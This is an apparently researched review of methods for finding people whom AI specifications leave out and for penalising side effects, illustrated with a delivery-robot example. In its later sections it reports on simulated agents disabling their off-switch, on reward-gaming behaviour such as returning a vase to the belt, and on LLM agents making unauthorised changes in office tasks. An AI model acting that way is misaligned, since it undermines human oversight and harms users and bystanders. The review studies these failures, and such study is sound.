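The calculation assumes that the teams work independently. If both had used the same template, they might have had 14 classes in common. The estimate would then be about 21, the number they had already listed between them, so the search would look finished. The teams also need to agree on what a class is. If one writes "residents" and the other writes "babies", "night-shift workers" and "people with bedrooms at the front", the estimate depends on how many of these count as a match.

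A more serious problem is that some classes are much harder to think of than others. The table compares the average results of three hypothetical cases.

| The true situation | Lists and overlap | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 classes; the first team finds each with a probability of 2/3, and the second with a probability of 1/2 | 20 and 15, with 10 in common | 30 | 5 | 5 |
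| The same 30 classes, plus 10 that neither team could think of | 20 and 15, with 10 in common | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 obvious classes that each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones that each finds 10% of the time | 20 and 20, with 16.4 in common | 24.4 | 0.8 | 16.4 |

The top two rows produce the same lists. Classes that neither team could think of add nothing to either list or to the overlap, so they don't affect the estimate, however many there are. In the bottom row, each team could have found any class, but both found mostly the obvious ones. Their lists overlap heavily, so the teams would conclude that they had missed at most one class when they had missed about 16.

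Software inspections have the same difficulty. In 2000, Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections and found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. They recommended versions that account for some defects being harder to find than others. With enough teams, those versions would help with the obscure classes in the bottom row, but not with classes that no team could think of.

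The delivery company could make the two teams as different as possible. One might fill in the onion model at head office while the other walks the robots' routes at night. Teams with different blind spots will probably share fewer classes, which raises the estimate and may make it too high. Overestimating is the safer error because it leads to some extra searching. The company therefore has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is high, though a low estimate would be a poor reason to stop.

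## Which of these methods could find omissions in alignment work?

Requirements engineers developed their search methods for projects with a known client and setting, and researchers have tried only a few of these methods on AI systems. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) argue that AI safety is a requirements problem. They discuss a thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, and they read this as an imprecise, incomplete requirement, a familiar difficulty in requirements engineering. They also point out that current safety standards for cars concentrate on functions that fail, whereas a superintelligence could be dangerous with every function working. The robots in Mill Lane are a modest example, since they wake people while doing what the company designed them to do.

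Kaindl and Ferdigg planned to send web questionnaires to people of different ages, business sectors and educational backgrounds, draft a specification from the answers, and return the draft to the same people for comment. This would gather wishes from many people who do not build AI. But anyone who missed the first questionnaire would not see the draft either, and infants and animals such as hedgehogs cannot fill in questionnaires. Kaindl and Ferdigg accept that their field has no general solution to incomplete specifications.

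Gaps in a specification do more damage as AI systems write more of the software. In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) use the term "specification overfitting" for software that meets its written requirements but fails in situations that nobody raised when the requirements were gathered. If the delivery company's specification leaves out noise, a coding model may write a route planner and tests that both ignore it, and every test will pass.

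The table matches the steps at which a class can drop out with methods that could catch the omission.

| Step | Likely omission | Method that could catch it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief | People whom neither the client nor the users mention | Role templates, referral, lists written by language models | People name more harms with a model's help; nobody has counted who is still missing |
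| What the system represents | People for whom the system has no category or input | STPA | Worked examples on three kinds of AI system |
| Written principles | People whom no principle protects | Public input, questions about the project's boundary | Public input changed one model's behaviour; effects on third parties unknown |
| Candidate answers | Answers that would spare third parties | Asking for varied answers, including one that suits each listed class | Works for differences between users' values; untested for third parties |
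| Choice of raters | People who never rate anything | Referral, recruitment from listed classes, surrogates | Very little |
| Combining judgements | Small groups that large ones outvote | A range of scores, or a separate term for the class | A range reveals disagreement among raters, but nothing about people outside the pool |
| Tests | Harms that no test question raises | Test cases built from STPA's losses and from incident reports | Tests exist for some known classes, such as patients |
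| Logs and complaints | People who never use the system | Site visits, comparing logs with maps, a complaints channel for outsiders | Mostly experience from ordinary software |

### STPA on machine learning

STPA, which works backwards from losses to the commands that could cause them, has the most detailed trials on AI of these methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and Shelby (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners for their first reactions to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists the ways each part or step could fail. They concluded that both could bring some structure to how companies assess social and ethical risks, but first reactions cannot show what either method would find.

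In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied both methods to software that generates pictures from text. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such software and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated it. The lead researcher analysed three stages, from preparing the training data to an artist's use of the product, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

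Developers often filter non-English text out of the training data, and they could easily miss that the filter may also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the software could serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers found this problem without access to the model, and they knew of no earlier discussion of it. Both FMEA and STPA revealed it, but STPA also revealed faults between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical guidelines might deliver their filtering rules too late for anyone to use them.

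The analysis was weaker on people outside the project. The researchers listed six losses based on what artists, engineers and responsible-AI staff valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None of these is specifically a loss to a person who appears in a generated picture. The researchers do mention sexual images made without consent, but their STPA links harmful content in the training data to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. An engineer working only from that list would treat a fake nude mainly as a problem for artists and the company.

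In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) extended the work to a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and a Canadian one that sets insulin doses. They found that STPA's main steps carried over, and wrote guidelines for adapting the rest. One addition covers changes after release, because retraining or new uses can leave a system's safeguards out of date. Each change can also affect people who were not on the original list of stakeholders.

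The losses listed for the sepsis system were injury or death of the babies, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation, and loss of patients' privacy. The babies come first even though they could not take part, presumably because nobody doubts that they matter. Their parents are not mentioned, although a false alarm would frighten them badly. They had little chance to add anything, because the lead researcher relied mainly on a published paper, apart from one preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist.

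Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing losses from published lists of harms, industry regulations and research with affected communities. Research with affected communities could have brought in the parents.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can draft a list of stakeholders in seconds. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that pairs each stakeholder with mistakes an AI system could make. Crowdworkers and GPT-3, an early language model, then completed sentences about how each mistake might harm that stakeholder. The researchers tried five scenarios: hiring, loans, medical diagnosis, and detecting toxic language on social media and in workplace messages. They judged only 7% of the 4,113 completions to be nonsense or not a harm.

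Crowdworkers and GPT-3 together listed a wider variety of harms than either did alone. In the workplace scenario, each source averaged about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and the two combined averaged 19. Some of that increase probably came from having twice as many completions.

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people with experience in responsible AI, who brainstormed before seeing the tool's results. All nine saw sensible harms in the results that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the human moderators in the social media scenario, despite knowing how stressful their job is. Another said that other applicants and an applicant's family are easy to overlook in hiring. But the researchers had written the hiring list by hand, as an example for GPT-3 to follow, so GPT-3 did not come up with those two groups.

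AHA! also starts from an AI system's mistakes. The robots in Mill Lane make no mistakes by the company's standards, so a team using the tool might list the residents and still never consider the noise of a robot that is working properly.

The tool in *Farsight* (2024) starts from possible uses instead. It shows a developer related news reports and an editable branching diagram of uses, stakeholders and harms. In a trial at Google, 42 people who write prompts for language models listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then used Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide on a different system, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the final list than in the first, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.1 fewer. Of the three aids, Farsight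 did the most to make people consider stakeholders who don't use the system.

On average, raters considered the harms people listed after using Farsight just as likely and severe as the harms the same people had listed before. This is weak evidence of quality, because the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. All seven raters worked on responsible AI, and four had co-written the paper.

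Some participants also rejected the tool's suggestions. One was that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Several participants thought such harms crucial, but others argued against considering people who don't use the system. A tool like this can turn an omission into a deliberate exclusion, which is some progress because others can contest the decision.

Researchers can also remove stakeholders from a list after a model has written it. In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), GPT-4 proposed many roles affected by AI in hiring and in medical diagnosis. The researchers kept four for each, partly for practical reasons: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company for hiring, and patients, marginalised groups of patients, developers and the healthcare institution for diagnosis. Neither list includes families or rival applicants. The researchers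 then had 251 students and ChatGPT judge how biased systems might harm each role, but excluded harms to social systems because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions. These choices kept the study manageable but left out most third parties.

In some newer tools, language models play the stakeholders. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses invented stakeholders to show where judgements of risk conflict, and acknowledges that these may not capture the complexity of real situations. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), simulated people discuss the risks of chatbot companions. The paper warns that they may caricature marginalised groups, and recommends using them only to start a human discussion. Its evaluation did not include mental health clinicians, social workers or vulnerable groups.

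Other tools draw on real events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which summarises the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. This makes invented consequences less likely, but a class that journalists never noticed will not be in the articles.

Models therefore seem able to remind people of stakeholders they had forgotten, and researchers account for at least some of the familiar groups on the final lists. It is much less clear whether models miss the same obscure classes that people do. The trials of AHA!, Farsight and ECHO did not compare a model's list with a record of whom a system eventually harmed. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 or GPT-4 and could probably suggest more stakeholders. But two of them would be a poor choice for a capture–recapture estimate, because they were trained on much of the same text and are likely to miss the same stakeholders.

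### Public input into a model's principles

Developers can also ask the public what principles a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 American adults propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on them showed less social bias, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

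Reducing a model's bias could benefit third parties, because users often ask models about other people. But tests of social bias mostly cover stereotypes about well-known groups, so they would not show whether the model gave more weight to the interests of people who live beside waiting robots.

The organisers chose participants to reflect the American population by age, gender, income and region. This excluded children and everyone abroad, and it could not include animals or future people. It could also miss small groups by chance. If a group makes up one in a thousand adults, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of its members ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). Even if the sample includes one, that person still has to think to connect their problem with AI.

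*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles chosen by most participants govern the model even for users who disagree. The organisers partly addressed this by favouring proposals that had support across the main opinion groups. Voting is probably not the main obstacle for the residents of Mill Lane, since most people would support a principle that protects sleeping neighbours if somebody proposed one.

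OpenAI has funded similar experiments. In 2025 it compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries and changed parts of the document. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* nonetheless concludes that developers do not seem to have adopted such methods in a meaningful way.

A national project might have more reason to. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeated rounds of public participation in writing the constitution for a country's own open-source model, with Denmark as the example. It argues that such a project has a democratic legitimacy commercial developers cannot claim. Repeated rounds could especially help omitted classes, because people harmed after one round could speak up in the next. A Danish process would still need surrogates for people outside Denmark whom the model affects.

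### Duties to name the people affected

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to name affected groups. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment has to identify the categories of people likely to be affected in that setting, the risks to each, and what the organisation will do if those risks materialise.

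The Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under that later date, researchers would not have many compulsory assessments to study for some time.

Article 27 would not help Mill Lane, because the delivery company is a private business and planning where parcel robots wait is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses a system, not its developer. A hospital might discover an omitted class while completing its assessment, but by then the developer has already trained the model, and may never see the assessment.

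Voluntary standards are broader. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends documenting effects on people, communities, organisations, society and the planet, and counts people as affected even if they never interact with the system. Both definitions would include the residents, but the organisation would still have to identify them.

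ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, offers a more specific procedure. Its draft *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project* adapts the onion model to AI and includes the environment as a stakeholder. It treats any list a company writes internally as incomplete and "always open". However, its category for people directly affected is "consumers", which doesn't fit the residents, and the next ring out covers society in general.

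There is little evidence on how completed assessments treat third parties. The closest is from Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that the corporate filings they examined rarely disclosed risks to social systems. Those filings are written for investors, so impact assessments might cover third parties better. But an assessor could write "members of the public" and technically cover Mill Lane without considering noise.

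Organisations may also automate impact assessments. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, note that these assessments can be difficult for small and medium-sized organisations, and build on AHA! to partly automate them. If many organisations used the same tool, a class of stakeholders that it overlooked could be missing from all their assessments.

### What does not carry over to a general-purpose model

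An engineer at the delivery company can walk the robots' routes at night, but the firm that trained the language model has no single setting to inspect, because the same model may plan deliveries, draft eviction letters and advise on feeding a baby. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image generator. When they defined the system as any use of the product, the definition was too vague for them to work out which hazards anyone could control, so they analysed how people make and share a specific output, such as a storyboard.

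Analysing uses one at a time takes a lot of work but is possible. At 10 to 12 hours for each of three stages, STPA would take 30 to 36 hours per use, so a thousand uses would take 30,000 to 36,000 hours, or up to about twenty years of one person's work. A large AI company could pay for that, and language models could do much of the analysis. Covering uses that nobody has predicted is harder.

Listing everyone a general-purpose model affects is also unhelpful, because the list would include nearly everyone. Li and colleagues found that in all but one of the incidents involving political or economic harm, the harm fell on society, which an engineer cannot interview. It is more useful to define classes of people by their relationship to a task, such as "people trying to sleep near a machine that the user is placing", which covers many streets and machines at once. How broad to make each class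 is a matter of judgement. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups can always be divided further, while overly broad ones hide important differences.

Some classes are easier to find because the model affects them whatever its users do. Ziems and colleagues mention workers who read disturbing material to make models safer, and people whose web pages end up in the training data without their knowledge. A developer could find both groups with ordinary methods, by tracing where its data and labour come from.

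A listed class of stakeholders gets no protection until the developer turns its interests into training data, a rule or a test. Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that value-sensitive design is good at finding out what stakeholders value but lacks concrete ways to build those values into a system. Their proposals include making each value traceable to design decisions and judging a system by its behaviour, but they have not yet tried these on a real system.

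### From a name on a list to a change in training

Most of the trials described so far stop at a list or a set of principles. Mishra and colleagues' test of an explicit instruction comes closest to covering all the steps, but everyone already knew that patients mattered. An invented example can show the remaining steps.

Suppose the firm asks a language model who might be harmed by plans to park equipment overnight, and its list includes "nearby residents". A tester then follows a client's logs to Mill Lane, where residents say the warning beeps are worse than the motors, and a nurse who works nights says daytime noise is just as bad. The firm therefore defines the class as people trying to sleep within earshot, at any hour.

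Before changing anything, the firm writes 100 planning problems in which the fastest waiting place is beside homes and the prompt doesn't mention noise. The model chooses a quieter place in 25 of them.

The obvious remedy is to add comparisons from people who speak for the residents. Suppose ordinary raters prefer the depot plan to the Mill Lane plan 20% of the time, and the residents' surrogates always prefer it. If surrogates supply a share $s$ of the comparisons, the depot plan wins a share

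$$0.2(1-s) + s = 0.2 + 0.8s.$$

If surrogates supply a tenth of the comparisons, the depot wins only 28% of the total, and a reward model trained on the pooled data still scores Mill Lane higher. The depot scores higher only when surrogates supply more than 37.5%. Recruiting a few residents would make the data more representative without changing which plan scores best.

The firm instead adds a separate term that subtracts half a point for each person a plan would wake. In the original example, the lane then scores $400 - 30 \times 0.5 = 385$ and the depot scores 392. The firm also makes sure the candidate answers include at least one quiet plan, and trains the model again. It has a different team write more tests, because the people who wrote the training problems might repeat their own omissions. The table gives invented results for 100 problems of each kind.

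| Situation | Response the firm wants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes beside the fastest waiting place | Choose somewhere quieter | 25 | 80 |
| Warehouses beside the fastest waiting place | Choose the fastest place | 97 | 94 |
| Homes beside the fastest place for a generator | Choose somewhere quieter | 24 | 52 |
| The model assigns the robots itself, after a request for the fastest deliveries | Keep them away from homes | 10 | 45 |

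The warehouse problems are a check on whether the model has simply learned to avoid the fastest place. The drop from 97 to 94 could easily be chance. The generator problems show that some of what it learned applies only to robots, so the next round of training needs more kinds of machine. The model still sends robots to people's homes in more than half of the problems where it acts for itself, and a firm that had tested only its advice would have missed this.

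The new plans may also disturb somebody else. If people sleep in a hostel behind the depot, the firm has only moved the noise, so it needs to repeat its search for affected people at the places the new plans use. Dispatchers may also ignore the new advice, so the firm needs to measure the noise in Mill Lane and talk to the residents again.

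## Can a system protect parties whom nobody listed?

The delivery company could add a term for the residents of Mill Lane only after somebody thought of them. Several methods aim to limit harm without a complete list of the people at risk. Researchers developed the main ones between 2017 and 2021 and tested them mostly on simulated robots in small grids. Researchers working on language-model agents have recently taken up some of the same ideas.

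### Penalising side effects

To stop a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room, a designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need one for lamps and everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalised disruption in general. At each step the robot receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

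where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the robot acts, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference counts. With a suitable $\beta$, the robot goes round the vase, which costs only a little time, but still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

The simplest measure of difference is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make that impossible, so both carry the maximum penalty. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state $s$, on average:

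$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(x; s)$ ranges from 0, if the robot can never get from $x$ to $s$, to 1, if it is already there. In one test, a box blocked the way to the goal. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Robots using the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, and robots using relative reachability took the longer route.

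The choice of baseline matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues tried using the state of the world when the robot started, in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a customer. The robot took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from that baseline. A delivery robot with the same kind of baseline might block a removal van to stop a family leaving Mill Lane.

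Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. This stopped the interference. But when the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell, several versions of the penalty made it collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

The "stepwise" baseline avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. It needs a forecast of delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks after the robot puts it on a belt, and a sensible definition of doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, which would spill the driver's coffee anyway, so spilling it while driving would add no penalty. For a delivery robot, doing nothing presumably means staying put. A robot already idling in Mill Lane would therefore incur no penalty for staying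 there all night, and the method could deter it only from driving in.

### Whose options does the penalty protect?

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the robot's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

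$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the robot could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The robot then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

where $R$ is its ordinary reward, $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is, and Scale corrects for the size of the auxiliary rewards.

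The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers attached to states, and as few as five of these rewards made the robot cautious. This works because serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer should have specified. The table shows how the robots did in five small tests.

| Method | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Rescues a vase without putting it back | Lets a pallet reach a person |
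|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, "never acted" baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, "never acted" baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot in the bottom row had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch because it could not predict a shutdown two steps away. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability, too, would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

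The second test appeared to protect a bystander because the simulated person disappeared on contact. The robot could then no longer reach any state that included the person, so it lost options of its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation because the futures it protects are the agent's own. Waking a resident of Mill Lane does not change where a robot can go or what it can deliver. Unless the robot's model of the world records who is asleep, the penalty for keeping thirty people awake could be close to zero.

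Yang and colleagues identify another gap, which is that a bystander may still be able to get everywhere, but only when somebody else allows it. If a robot blocked a front door and moved aside only when it chose to, the street would still count as accessible, but the person inside would have lost control over when to leave. They propose adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective, which would capture that loss. But the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take, which is hard if nobody knows who the bystanders are.

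### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

A more direct approach is to reward a robot for leaving the world in a good state for whoever comes next. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent its usual reward $r_1$, multiplied by $\alpha_1$, until it finished its task. On the final step, which leaves the world in state $s'$, it received

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s').$$

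Each $V(s')$ is the future reward that somebody else might expect from that state, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ correctly describes other people's prospects. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's reward against everyone else's. The designer doesn't need to know who the other people are or how many there are.

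Suppose the delivery company has never checked whether anyone sleeps in Mill Lane, but thinks there is a probability $p$ that thirty people do. It subtracts half a point for each person woken, so waiting there loses an expected $15p$ points. Waiting in the lane gets eight more parcels delivered on time than waiting at the depot, so the depot scores higher once $p$ exceeds $8/15$, or about 0.53. A cautious variant uses the worst $V$ that could be true instead of the average. The depot would then score higher however small $p$ was, unless somebody might also be sleeping behind the depot, in which case this variant could rule out both places.

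A third variant penalises making others worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. In one simulated game, agents played with a doll and left it somewhere for the next player. An agent using the averaging formula moved the doll closer to most of the other players, while an agent using the third variant left it where it was because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested agents working at the same time, using a version of the formula that adds the other agent's reward at every step. Two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. With $\alpha_1$ fixed at 1, the considerate agent's behaviour depended on its coefficient for the other agent.

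| Coefficient for the other agent | What the considerate agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first threshold is $1/90$, because returning the key takes 1 point from one agent and saves the other agent 90, the same ratio as in the test for a harmful omission. A coefficient of just over 1% prevents almost all the damage. Raising it above 1 only moves eight points from one agent to the other.

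Too high a coefficient for one agent can harm another. In another simulation, the shortest path to an exit crossed an agent's garden. The considerate agent walked through the garden when its coefficient for the owner was 0 and went around it when the coefficient was 1. When the coefficient was 10, it built a fence, losing 50 points, and the fence forced a third agent to take the long way too.

The formula can include rivers and the climate as well as people, so it could cover the hedgehogs. But the designer has to supply the possible descriptions $V$, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain realistic ones. They suggest observing the environment, simulating it or asking a crowd. They also note that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales. An interest missing from all the descriptions gets no weight, just as in the original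 objective.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass, but the robot comes to a field of lava. The reward contains no penalty for lava only because the designer never thought of it. The robot should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants in familiar places, and be careful elsewhere.

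They assume that a reward is a list of weights $w$ applied to features $\phi$, such as the number of grass squares crossed. If the designer wrote weights $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta \, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)} \, P(w).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average of the features when the robot follows $\tilde{w}$ in training, $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is how likely $w$ seemed beforehand. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ corrects for weights that would give a high score to anything the robot did. If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, so the designer's choice is equally good evidence for a lava weight of −100, 0 or +100. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the route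 that does best in the worst case, so it goes round the lava. (*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state with a reference point.)

The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the hardest tests, a cautious robot had no category for lava, only fifty numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava much better than a robot that took the reward literally, as long as the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both robots did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot had a fair chance of meeting lava mistaken for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference, because it had to match behaviour based on the software's labels with a simple weighting of the fifty numbers.

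This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. Being asked whether it matters if robots wait under bedroom windows might prompt staff at the delivery company to think about the residents for the first time.

A more serious objection, from Krakovna and colleagues, is that the method assumes the reward was right for the training environment. If the company tested its robots among warehouses, houses would be unfamiliar and the robots would keep away from them. But if it tested them in residential streets and never noticed the people they woke, the robots would wrongly infer that the company had considered those people and did not mind waking them.

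### Limiting impact and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that a robot will drive every attribute missing from its objective to its minimum value. They analyse two remedies. The first is to hold all the missing attributes at their starting values. If the objective values the attributes it includes as the human does, any increase in it is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. They expect this to be difficult to implement, because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

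A looser limit can still prevent most of the welfare loss. In the example of twelve units divided among classes A, B and C, where each class's welfare is the square root of its share, suppose the split starts at 4, 4, 4 and the objective omits C. A rule that no class may lose more than one unit stops the optimiser at 4.5, 4.5, 3. Total welfare is then 5.97, compared with 6 at the start and 4.90 without the rule, and C keeps most of its own welfare.

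The designer doesn't need to know that C exists. A rule that A and B may hold at most nine units between them has the same effect, because it limits what they can take from anyone. But the limit has to be based on the original split. If the company measured losses from the start of each month, C could lose one unit a month and have nothing left after four months.

Limits on change also preserve any existing injustice. Suppose A and B start with 5.5 units each and C starts with 1. A rule that no class may lose anything freezes total welfare at 5.69, below the possible 6, because C can gain only if A or B loses something. If the rule were loosened to allow a loss of one unit but the objective still omitted C, the optimiser would take C's only unit and split it between A and B.

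The second remedy is to revise the objective repeatedly. At regular intervals the human checks the state of the world, then keeps the proxy, changes it or switches the robot off. If the robot might be wasteful, no schedule of revisions can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot is efficient, the human can guarantee improvement by listing, at each review, the attributes for which another unit of resource would do the most good. This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews, and it ends once another unit of resource would do as much good for an unlisted attribute as for the listed ones.

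Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, the human names the attributes that would benefit most and least from another unit, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. If A and B start at 5.5 and C at 1, the human would first name C and A. The robot would divide their 6.5 units equally, which leaves A, B and C at 3.25, 5.5 and 3.25 and raises total welfare to 5.95. Naming B and C next would move the allocation to 3.25, 4.375 and 4.375, with a total of 5.99, and further rounds would approach 4 units each.

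These results assume that the human sees the whole state of the world at each review, including how C is doing. A manager whose monthly report covers only parcels and collisions could revise the robots' objective for years without adding a term for sleep.

### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. An agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket, for example. The agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. About half the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside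 the workspace, such as an email to an external recipient.

Ambiguous requests caused many of these failures. The benchmark counted any change as a violation if the agent should have asked a question first. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Results also varied by model, from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

These figures measure breaches of authorisation, not harm. If a dispatcher tells an agent to send forty robots to Mill Lane and it does so, the agent has breached nothing, even if someone is harmed. Sending a customer a useful reply that nobody requested counts as a failure.

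*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measured harm to an absent party more directly. Pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in shared code, and one sometimes edited its own files as a favour to the other. An absent team ran services that relied on the same code. On some tasks, the obvious edit would break one of those services, but a safe alternative would help the other agent just as much. Across four models, 43.7% of favours on these tasks harmed the absent team.

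The researchers then tried three remedies with one of the models, GPT-6 Luna: penalising harmful favours, listing the files the agents had edited before a failure, and identifying the exact edit that caused the failure. Each condition covered 200 tasks.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Requesting agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
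| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Exact edit that caused the failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, partly because the agents did fewer favours. Identifying the exact edit reduced harm by almost as much, while the agents helped each other more often. Feedback about consequences may therefore be the better remedy where it is available, although the differences between the three are small enough to be due to chance.

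All three remedies depended on tests that showed when the absent team's services had broken. Nobody has written such a test for the residents of Mill Lane. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not know everyone it affects, or may discover the harm only afterwards. They describe a stricter rule that allows a favour only if a reliable check shows that it will harm nobody else. They prove that the rule would work but did not test it, and the check would need to cover every affected party.

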